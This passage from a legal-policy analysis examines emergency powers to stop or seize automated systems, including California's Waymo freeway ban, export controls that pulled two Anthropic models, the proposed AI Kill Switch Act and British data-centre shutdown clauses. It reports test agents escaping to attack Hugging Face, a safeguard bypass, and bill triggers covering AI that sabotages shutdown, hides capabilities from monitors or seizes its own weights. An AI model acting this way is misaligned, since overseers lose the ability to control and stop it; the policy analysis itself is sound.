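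Safety regulators have a different power under 49 U.S.C. 20104, which lets the Transportation Secretary immediately impose restrictions and prohibitions when an unsafe condition or practice creates an emergency that threatens death, injury or significant environmental harm. The Secretary has delegated this power to the Federal Railroad Administration. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people, after entering a 50-mile-per-hour curve at more than twice that speed. Days later the agency ordered Amtrak to change its automatic train control system to enforce the limit there, and to look for similar curves elsewhere on its busiest route.

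The Amtrak order is a useful precedent because it changed how an automated system controlled trains without the government taking over the railroad. A similar order could forbid a railroad from running trains under a faulty AI dispatcher, but the trains could keep moving only if the railroad had people ready to dispatch them. Amtrak's own engineers understood the system and could alter it within days. A railroad might not be able to do that with an AI system it had bought from someone else.

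| Power | Trigger | Who runs the service afterward | Does it go beyond reallocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Military airlift need that volunteers cannot meet | The airline | No |
| VISA | Military sealift need that ordinary arrangements cannot meet | The shipping company | No |
| Vessel requisition | Presidential proclamation | Whoever the government chooses | Yes, if it can find a crew |
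| Wartime control of transport | Time of war | The government, probably through existing staff | Yes, but it supplies no replacement for the software |
| Rail service order | Serious failure of rail traffic | The same railroad or another one | Only if another railroad takes over |
| Rail safety order | Emergency hazard of death, injury or environmental harm | The same railroad, under restrictions | Yes, if the railroad can operate without the banned system |

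### Clearing the sky on September 11, 2001

Stopping a transport system can be dangerous, because an aircraft in flight needs somewhere to land. At about 9:45 a.m. on September 11, 2001, after a hijacked airliner had hit the Pentagon, managers at the Federal Aviation Administration's national command center ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. The agency had never given such an order. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, and by shortly after noon the sky was clear of commercial flights.

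Such a brief order was enough because thousands of people could work out the details, without anyone having to write or test a new program first. Controllers divided the traffic among airports and kept aircraft apart as they descended. Pilots judged whether they had enough fuel and whether the suggested runway was long enough, and if not, asked for another airport. Canada took in more than 200 flights already on their way from overseas.

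The radar, radios and cockpit automation all worked that morning, however, so the episode does not show that pilots and controllers could have managed without them. A fire near Chicago in September 2014 is better evidence. A contractor disabled a major air traffic control center by setting fire to its communications equipment. Neighboring centers took over its airspace, and some of its controllers traveled to help them. Airlines still canceled thousands of flights, and the center took more than two weeks to recover. People could replace part of the failed system, but they needed working equipment at the other centers and could handle less traffic at first.

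The 2001 order also stopped commercial flights but did not restore them. Passengers and aircraft were in the wrong cities, and flights began to return only two days later. They could restart because the system still worked and the government had only told people to stop using it.

### California's emergency zones for driverless cars

Officials can tell a driverless fleet to leave an area as easily as they can tell pilots to land, but the fleet's own software has to carry out the instruction. California uses a system called emergency geofencing. A geofence is a map boundary that a vehicle's software recognizes. An official sends the manufacturer a message identifying the area its vehicles should leave or avoid.

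The threshold for using this power is low. State law, as reproduced by CounselStack, defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to prevent or reduce harm to life, health, property or essential public services. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can all send a message without waiting for the governor. But the text on FindLaw gives manufacturers 30 business days to respond when an official first gives notice of wanting to use the system, so fire departments should sign up well before they need it.

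*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an April announcement from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes the rest of the scheme. Driverless vehicles may not enter the zone during the incident, and any already inside must leave. The department can restrict or suspend a manufacturer's permit if its vehicles do not comply.

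Under the widely quoted two-minute deadline, the manufacturer must *issue direction* to its fleet in that time, but the vehicles don't have to be gone by then. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that commenters thought a draft definition of an "avoidance area" went beyond the statute, and the department changed it to match the statute. If the fleet's software ignored the instruction, the manufacturer could have met its duty while its cars were still blocking a fire engine. The fire crew would have to deal with the cars, although the department could punish the company later.

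A geofencing message can send driverless cars away from a wildfire, but it cannot direct them to pick up residents who have no car. Officials might also want heavy driverless trucks, which the April rules allow in the state, to carry water or food. For either use, they would need a contract with the company, or the federal government could use its priority and allocation powers, but the company's software would still do the driving.

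### The order against Waymo

California went further on November 11, 2026, and barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The department found that driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

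*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May. In a recall report to federal regulators the next month, the company described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering work zones on freeways that were closed to traffic. It resumed service later in the year. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department concluded the earlier corrective measures had not solved the problem.

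The department used its power to change Waymo's permit. The April rules let it limit a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, so it could close the freeways to Waymo and leave city streets open. This causes less disruption than suspending the whole service. It is also easier to justify quickly, because the department needs evidence only about the part of the service it is restricting.

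The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the faults. Waymo's engineers have to repair the software, and regulators have to judge whether the repair works. That can be hard to judge. In 2026, a fix that seemed good enough to resume service did not prevent more incursions. The department could demand more testing or a longer trial with people at the wheel, but it has no working software of its own to install.

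In response to the order, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the department has no authority. It did so voluntarily, and it could control its cars. If the software had stopped accepting new boundaries, the cars would have stayed on the freeway and Waymo would have been in breach of the order.

### Why the state cannot drive the cars

Geofencing messages and permit restrictions limit what a manufacturer's fleet may do, but the manufacturer passes those limits to its software, and the state does not get the controls. California also regulates two kinds of remote workers who help driverless cars. A remote driver drives the vehicle, while a remote assistant advises the software, which keeps driving. The state sets these workers' qualifications and training, but manufacturers provide them, and the state has no control room of its own.

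First responders can intervene in one car at a time. Manufacturers must give them access to a manual override system, train them to use it, and answer their calls within 30 seconds. An officer who reaches a stalled car could therefore move it out of an ambulance's way even if the company's network were down, provided that the override did not depend on the network. This would take back control of individual cars, but it would be slow across a whole fleet. If 1,000 driverless cars stopped across a city and a trained responder needed 15 minutes to reach and move each one, 50 responders would need five hours to clear the roads and would be unavailable for other emergencies during that time.

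A person can drive a driverless car if it has a steering wheel, and Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. But hiring enough drivers for a whole driverless fleet would take far longer than a day, and they could not drive vehicles without manual controls. California might want to require such controls in every vehicle, but federal law could prevent it. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm publication, warns that the state's existing design requirements, such as a two-way voice device, may intrude on federal authority over vehicle design. A steering-wheel requirement would be at least as open to that challenge. California has a stronger legal basis for deciding where driverless cars may operate, so for now it can more easily take them off a road than make sure someone can drive them.

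## Ordering an AI model or data center to shut down

California can order Waymo off the freeways because driverless fleets need a state permit. Companies need no federal permit to offer AI models to the public, and Congress has passed no law designed to stop a model that goes wrong. Lawmakers in Washington and London proposed shutdown powers in 2026. The US government has already used export-control rules to force a company to withdraw two models.

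### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. With the safeguards bypassed, the model could find software security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

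On paper, the order only changed who could use the models, which is closer to reallocation than to a shutdown. It became a shutdown because the company had no way to cut off only the users the order covered. An official drafting a similar order should find out beforehand whether the company can do that. The models were also new, so few hospitals or utilities could have come to depend on them. Losing a model for 19 days would be far more serious for a grid company whose scheduler was built on it.

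The legal basis was weak. Export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that Commerce's export bureau has said potential access does not count as a release. Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

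The withdrawal also undercut the administration's claim that its oversight of AI was voluntary. An executive order earlier that month had set up a "voluntary framework" for sharing new models with the government and disclaimed any licensing requirement. As Just Security noted, the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without statutory authority. Yet within weeks of the order, Anthropic had withdrawn two models and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies, apparently at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* called the result a licensing system in practice.

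### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents from one of its tests had carried out that month's attack on Hugging Face. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives.

The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update these definitions within 90 days and every year afterward, so it could widen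 or narrow the law's coverage without new legislation.

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider milder measures when writing the detailed rules, such as slowing the model or disabling one of its capabilities.

DHS could issue an emergency order after any of these incidents, provided that it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for flaws):

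- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

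A company would have 15 days to report an incident. On a failing grid, DHS would probably hear about the blackout first.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and decide whether an incident had occurred. The Secretary could then order the company to take any proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

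A company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that just met the $500 million revenue test would owe that entire amount in 25 days. By comparison, the maximum fine for disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act is $10,000. But DHS could impose the new penalties only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so in the first hours of a crisis it would do better to ask the attorney general to seek a court order.

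The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he would be in a good position to promote a new version next year.

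### Would the bill have covered the events behind it?

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to both the OpenAI breach and the Anthropic withdrawal. It says Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. But the bill might not have covered either case.

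Broadband Breakfast notes that the OpenAI breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill exempts structured testing and covers technology that companies offer to others. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that the agents left that environment when they reached the open internet. That reading is sensible, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the argument does not address the fact that the model was unreleased. Congress could fix both problems by ending the exemption once a system escapes its test and by covering models that companies use only internally.

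The Anthropic case is harder to fit into the bill. The fear was that people would bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking. A model that helps a hacker is doing what its user asked, which isn't obviously the same as pursuing an unintended goal, and no one had reported deaths or $100 million in damage. Fable 5 was also new, so it had no revenue from the previous year. If DHS applied the revenue test to each model separately, every company's newest model would be exempt at first. DHS could avoid this by treating successive versions of a model as one technology.

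The winter grid case from the opening is also uncertain. If the scheduler disobeys its operator, the loss-of-control trigger fits well. If it misreads its weather data, a lawyer could argue that it is pursuing the right goal badly, and DHS might have to wait until the blackout had killed 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. A scheduler that the grid company had trained in-house for a few million dollars would not be covered.

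### The British proposals

British proposals would let ministers shut down data centers as well as AI systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed one as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system running in one.

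The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could act before anyone had died and even if nobody had acted maliciously, so the clause could cover a scheduler blacking out homes because of a bug.

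The regulations would require data center operators to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, provide secure communication channels for the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator could not reopen until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent a repeat. Breaking these rules would be a crime. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking them or about to do so, the regulations could let the minister, or someone the minister chose, close the premises or turn off the systems. This step-in power would only cover stopping the service.

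The minister would have to send Parliament the reasons for a shutdown order within seven days. If officials closed an operator's premises or turned off its systems, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements or order compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that data centers would get as much notice as possible. But the clause requires only written notice of the action taken "as soon as reasonably practicable", so the notice could arrive after the machines were off.

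Eleven other MPs from several parties backed the clause, as did ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. The House of Commons finished with the bill on June 16, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The bill apparently left the Commons without the power, since peers later proposed something similar in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted ministers to be able to shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centers if national security was threatened. He stressed that ministers would use the power only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

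The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has also argued for emergency powers over AI. Legislating early gives data centers time to install shutdown switches and practice using them before ministers need to order a shutdown. A law passed during a crisis might give ministers the same authority over data centers that have no safe way to shut down.

The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, offered an alternative in a statement to Parliament. He said officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and were considering changing the bill so that companies would report near misses and share lessons from incidents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

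A week later the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new government clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Officials could learn from inspections which services depend on a model and whether its developer can stop it, but inspections alone would not stop the model.

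The bill was still before Parliament on November 16, with a major vote due eight days later, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

### Copies that an order cannot reach

The British government argued that blocking a dangerous model domestically would achieve little if the same system remained available abroad or foreign developers built another, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed a BBC report. This is a serious problem with models that anyone can download, because even the developer cannot turn off copies of the weights on other people's machines. The US bill directs DHS to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, but does not specify how to stop the copies.

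The argument is weaker for a model that runs only on servers its developer controls. Many of the leading developers are American, so one US order could stop a developer's model in every data center the company uses. A British order to a single data center would be easier to get around, because the developer might keep serving British customers from another country. Cutting the data center's electricity would have the same weakness.

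Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, had earlier supported Sobel's clause, arguing that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on threats within its borders. Miotti said the power would help if attackers were using British data centers for cyberattacks. This partly answers the government's later objection, because shutting down a site takes away its computing power even if other copies survive, and might slow an attack enough for its targets to defend themselves. Miotti also said the power would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But Sobel's clause would probably not apply then, because it requires an existing failure involving an AI system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services.

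Britain also depends on models that other governments can switch off. Mark Boost, the chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that relying on foreign technology gives overseas companies and governments "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. The June withdrawal supports his concern, because a US order about one company's safeguards took two models away from users worldwide. A shutdown power would let a British minister turn off a model in a British data center, but the minister still could not make an American company turn one back on against US orders.

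### Limiting abuse

Under the US bill, the Secretary must find that a covered incident has occurred before ordering a shutdown. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) criticizes the bill and overstates this power in its headline, which warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". But some of the triggers do leave a lot to judgment. For example, experts could disagree over whether a model concealed an intention or merely produced a confusing record of what it did. The Secretary who made the finding would also decide the company's request for reconsideration.

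The June withdrawal gives critics some reason for concern. The administration had already been fighting Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the administration was using the law to punish a company it disliked. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, and the Amazon researchers' discovery gave officials a separate reason to act. But the export rules did not require a public finding that the model had caused harm, which made the suspicion harder to dispel.

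Supporters can argue that this is a reason to pass the bill. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", and the commentary in Transformer notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. A law with defined triggers and a route to court would be better than another improvised use of export controls. But the bill would not stop Commerce from using export controls again, and an administration that could not show a covered incident could try them instead. The sponsors' argument would be stronger if the bill ruled this out.

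The orders also have no expiration date. An order under section 215A of the Federal Power Act lapses after 15 days unless the president makes a new finding, and a shutdown order could work the same way. Court review alone might be too slow. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the first order for the Campbell coal plant about 16 months after the Energy Department issued it. Unless a court suspended a shutdown order early in the case, an AI company would have lost many of its customers after that long. The US bill also doesn't provide for compensation, whereas Sobel's clause would let the High Court award it.

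### Services that need the model

Shutting down a model also cuts off hospitals and utilities that rely on it. Supporters answer that the US bill allows a graduated response. Suppose a developer's model schedules power plants for four regional grid companies, and the model starts holding back power in the north. Dispatchers in the north and south have practiced scheduling by hand, but the eastern and western companies no longer have anyone who can do it. DHS could give the developer one of several orders.

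| Order to the developer | In the north | In the other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the northern company's account | Dispatchers take over | The model keeps running and may develop the same fault |
| Return the northern company to last year's version | Automatic scheduling resumes if the old version still works | The model keeps running and may develop the same fault |
| Shut the model down for everyone | Dispatchers take over | Southern dispatchers take over, but nobody can schedule the eastern and western plants |

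If each region needs 20,000 megawatts, shutting down the whole model would put 40,000 megawatts of demand at risk in two regions where nothing had gone wrong. Suspending one account would be a better first step unless the model was evading control or the same fault was about to appear elsewhere. In those cases DHS might have to shut down the whole model and accept a wider blackout.

The bill gives little guidance on how to make that choice. DHS must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules for covered companies, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill mentions moving a service to a backup system or an earlier version only as a measure DHS must consider in its rules. The Secretary could probably order such a move anyway, because the bill does not limit emergency orders to the actions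 it lists. But if the move required changes to the grid company's own software, the developer could not complete it alone. DHS could not use the bill to order the grid company to make those changes, because a utility that uses a model without offering it to others is not a covered company.

The developer must notify users as soon as practicable, but the bill does not require notice before the shutdown, so the grid company's dispatchers might learn of the order only when the scheduler stopped responding. Even ten minutes' notice would give them time to save the current schedule and telephone the plants.

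Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that reliable shutdown controls will let developers put AI into higher-stakes uses, as brakes let cars go fast. The comparison works for an AI agent that books travel, because the customer can usually wait, but a power grid cannot stop as safely because its customers need electricity continuously. If a reliable off switch led companies to put AI into more control rooms and let their manual skills fade, a shutdown could do more damage.

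Sobel's clause has a similar weakness. Its emergency exercises would test whether a data center could receive a shutdown order and carry it out safely, but not whether a hospital could treat patients or a utility could schedule its plants while the data center was off. The clause would also bar the data center from reopening until its operator had taken preventive steps, which could prolong the outage for a customer whose manual fallback failed an hour into the shutdown. A better rule would include essential customers in the exercises and allow a temporary, supervised restart if keeping the system off became more dangerous than running it.

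The British government has itself proposed a different power that may be better suited to reclaiming a service. In September it put forward amendments, printed in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, that would let ministers give directions to a company whose work is essential to the economy or daily life. A minister could require the company to stop using a supplier's product, or to remove, disable or modify it. The minister would first have to judge that the supplier's goods or services could create a risk to national security, and that the direction was necessary and proportionate.

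Such a direction could require a British grid company to disconnect its AI scheduler, even if the model ran abroad, without affecting the developer's other customers. The company also employs the dispatchers who would have to take over. The direction would have to allow a reasonable time for compliance, which the dispatchers could use to test a manual schedule before the disconnection. The minister could make the company appoint an expert to help, but the amendment requires expertise in the security of computer systems, not in running a grid. If the company had no dispatchers able to do the work, disconnecting the faulty scheduler would leave the plants without instructions.

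## Taking possession of a business, paying for it and giving it back

A British minister who orders a grid company to disconnect its scheduler still depends on that company to keep the power on. If the government takes possession of the business, it also acquires the owner's right to decide who works the controls. US presidents often seized businesses during the two world wars, usually because of labor disputes, and could generally rely on workers who already knew the job. Few of the statutes behind those seizures survive, and the remaining ones are poorly suited to a cloud company that is willing to cooperate but cannot control its AI.

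### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

By December 1917, freight for the war in Europe had jammed ports and rail yards in the eastern United States. President Wilson took over the railroads at noon on December 28, under the 1916 transport law. He appointed Treasury Secretary William McAdoo director general.

McAdoo ran the competing lines as one system. He sent freight by the most direct route, whichever company owned the track, and shared locomotives and cars among the railroads. Company presidents ran their own lines until May 1918, when he replaced them with federal managers, mostly experienced railroad officers. The government could change how the trains ran, rather than only put military freight first, because nearly two million railroad workers kept working.

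Congress settled the terms three months after the takeover, in the Federal Control Act of March 1918. The government would pay each railroad an annual sum based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. It had to return the lines in substantially as good repair as it found them, within 21 months after a peace treaty was ratified. It gave them back on March 1, 1920, under that year's Transportation Act. Federal control cost the Treasury more than $1 billion, and the companies and the government went on arguing about upkeep for years.

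### Montgomery Ward, seized twice

*Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) reports that the government seized companies during labor disputes more than four dozen times in the Second World War. An ABA Journal history on a U.S. Courts site lists electric plants, water supplies and dams among the businesses that successive administrations took over.

From 1943, the main seizure statute was section 3 of the War Labor Disputes Act. It covered any plant, mine or facility equipped to manufacture, produce or mine articles useful to the war effort. Before seizing one, the president had to investigate and then proclaim that a labor dispute had interrupted work there, that the interruption would unduly delay the war effort, and that seizure was necessary to keep the facility running.

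The seizure of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company with 78,000 employees, tested how broadly those words applied. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract or obey the National War Labor Board. On April 25, 1944, President Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over the company's Chicago properties, and two days later soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The Secretary of War had objected that the Army needed its men for the war and should not use them as store clerks.

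After Avery was removed from the building, he could still manage most of the business's affairs by telephone. The executives of a cloud company could do far more remotely, and so could an AI system with working passwords. Officials who took a data center without changing its access credentials might control little more than who enters the building.

The American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018) records that the seizure was unpopular and that Commerce Secretary Jesse Jones returned the company to private management on May 9. Avery did not change his position on the union, and after another strike in December, Roosevelt had the War Department take over properties in several states. The government sued the same day, asking a court to declare its possession lawful and to stop the company and 16 of its officers from interfering.

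The government lost at first in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), when the federal district court for northern Illinois held that "production" did not include distribution, so the Act did not apply to a business that sold goods at retail. An appeals court reversed that decision, reading "production" to include handling and transporting goods. The War Department kept the properties during the appeal and returned them at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945. Because the dispute was over, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed. Neither side therefore has a binding precedent on whether a seizure law written for factories can apply to a company that mostly provides a service.

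### The Steel Seizure case

After months of failed negotiations, steelworkers were due to strike on April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, so a few hours before the strike was to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States.

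Truman cited no specific statute. Two laws let him take property, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis" (the opinions are on FindLaw). It relied instead on what it described as the president's inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe.

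In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. Black wrote that the president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers".

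Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which measures a president's power by what Congress has done.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A data center seizure of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | The government uses a seizure statute and meets its conditions |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | No statute applies, and a court finds that Congress left the question open |
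| Opposed the action, expressly or by implication | At its weakest | Congress has set conditions for seizures, and the president ignores them |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest. In 1947, while Congress was writing the Taft–Hartley Act on labor relations, the House voted by more than three to one against letting the president seize industries in an emergency. Congress chose mediation and temporary injunctions against strikes instead. The justices could therefore treat the lack of a seizure power in the Act as deliberate. If Congress had never considered the matter, Truman's lawyers could have argued that he was filling a gap.

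Justice Felix Frankfurter added that Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits. One law ended government operation of a seized plant sixty days after it was productive again. He also left open whether a president could seize property for a short, fixed period if the seizure ended automatically unless Congress approved it.

Three justices dissented, and their argument still has force. Congress may act too slowly in an emergency, and presidents had seized plants before. Chief Justice Fred Vinson pointed out that two members of the majority had taken a similarly broad view of presidential power when they were attorneys general. One of them was Jackson, who had defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941. The steel case also shows the damage a court loss can do, since the workers walked out after the ruling and stayed out for 53 days. But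 a president who wants to take over a failing cloud company will face Jackson's test and must first find a statute that authorizes it.

### The statutes that remain

The most suitable power for taking possession of a business no longer exists. Title II of the original Defense Production Act gave the president power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire when it renewed the Act in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act therefore no longer lets the government take the plant of a company that defies a rated order. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) lists the other powers that lapsed, including those over wages, prices and credit.

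Other seizure laws survive, apart from the wartime powers over transport and wire networks.

| Statute | What has to happen first | What the government can take |
|---|---|---|
| Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for articles or materials for the armed forces | Its plant, mine or other facility, to produce those goods |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War exists or is imminent, and a company refuses a military order | A plant that makes arms or necessary military supplies, or could readily do so |
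| 50 U.S.C. 82 | A company refuses or fails to give a Navy order the required priority, or refuses to make the goods | A factory equipped to produce ships or war material for the Navy |
| Section 16 of the Federal Power Act | The president states in a written order that the safety of the United States demands it | A power project with a federal license, in practice a hydroelectric one |

The last of these comes closest to helping in the opening case of the winter grid. *Temporary use by Government of project works for national safety*, in the U.S. Code, does not require a war or a refused order. If an AI scheduler were holding back the output of a licensed dam, the president could take over the dam and have its staff open the turbines by hand. The government would have to pay for using the property and restoring it. But the section does not cover gas, coal or nuclear plants, or the organization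 that schedules them, so it could return only part of the region's power supply to human control.

Officials can also condemn real estate, which means taking land or a lease through a court case and paying for it. They need a statute authorizing them to acquire property for the purpose, and money from Congress. With both, they can file a declaration, deposit the estimated price and obtain the lease at once, although a judge decides when the occupant must leave. This could get the government into a data center, but it would not provide the company's passwords, software licenses or engineers.

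### A cloud company that has refused nothing

Suppose an American cloud company hosts the grid's AI scheduler, which is failing, and the company's engineers cannot regain control of it. The company has answered every call from the government, and no agency has given it an order.

The government cannot use Section 18 yet, because it can take a facility only after a company refuses or fails to fill an order placed under that section. A rated order under the Defense Production Act would not count, so officials would have to place a new order and tell the company which law they were using.

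Officials could try to create the trigger deliberately by placing an order that the company cannot fill. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* applies to a company that "refuses or fails" to fill an order, so an honest attempt that failed because the company's AI kept disrupting the work might be enough. The wartime power in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* requires a refusal, which a cooperative company would not give.

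Even so, the plan has several weaknesses. The order must be for "articles or materials", and a court would probably regard computing time as a service. The Montgomery Ward appeals court stretched "production" to cover a retailer, but the retailer at least handled physical goods, and the court's judgment no longer stands. Congress must also have authorized buying the goods exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, which excludes electricity scheduling for homes and hospitals. If the order would cost more than $25 million, officials must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of a continuous session of Congress. At $10 million a month, an order lasting more than two and a half months would exceed that limit.

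If the company made its own processors and failed to deliver a batch to the Army, the government could take the factory, but only to produce what the government needed. It would be hard to justify using the seizure to repair a civilian grid scheduler in another building.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers many kinds of property and includes the power to "direct and compel" certain uses of it, but only if the declared threat comes substantially from abroad and a foreign country or national has an interest in the property. An American company's server hall does not become foreign property because a Norwegian pension fund owns some of the company's shares. The government might freeze a foreign customer's account on those servers, perhaps including a scheduler that a foreign firm ran there, but the customer's presence would not allow it to take over the company.

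That leaves the president's own constitutional power. A government lawyer would try to argue that the seizure falls in the zone of twilight because the 1947 vote concerned strikes and the 1953 lapse only ended a Korean War measure. Both points are fair, and Congress has never voted on seizing a company to stop a runaway AI system. The lawyer could strengthen the case by limiting the seizure to, say, ten days unless Congress approved more, a possibility Frankfurter left open.

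The company would reply that Congress has written seizure laws for factories, ships, dams, transport and wires, each with its own trigger, and that a president who ignores all of those triggers is acting against Congress's will. Jackson used much the same reasoning in 1952, when he said Congress had "not left seizure of private property an open field". The company's argument is the stronger one, but it would be weaker if the AI were attacking other systems and people would die before Congress could meet. A judge might then see the seizure as closer to firefighting than to industrial policy.

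A cooperative company can sign an agreement that lets federal engineers into the building and gives them administrator access. This is simpler than compulsory possession because the government needs no seizure statute and keeps the help of the company's staff. Compulsion is worth the legal risk mainly when the owners refuse, disappear or cannot agree among themselves.

### What the government owes

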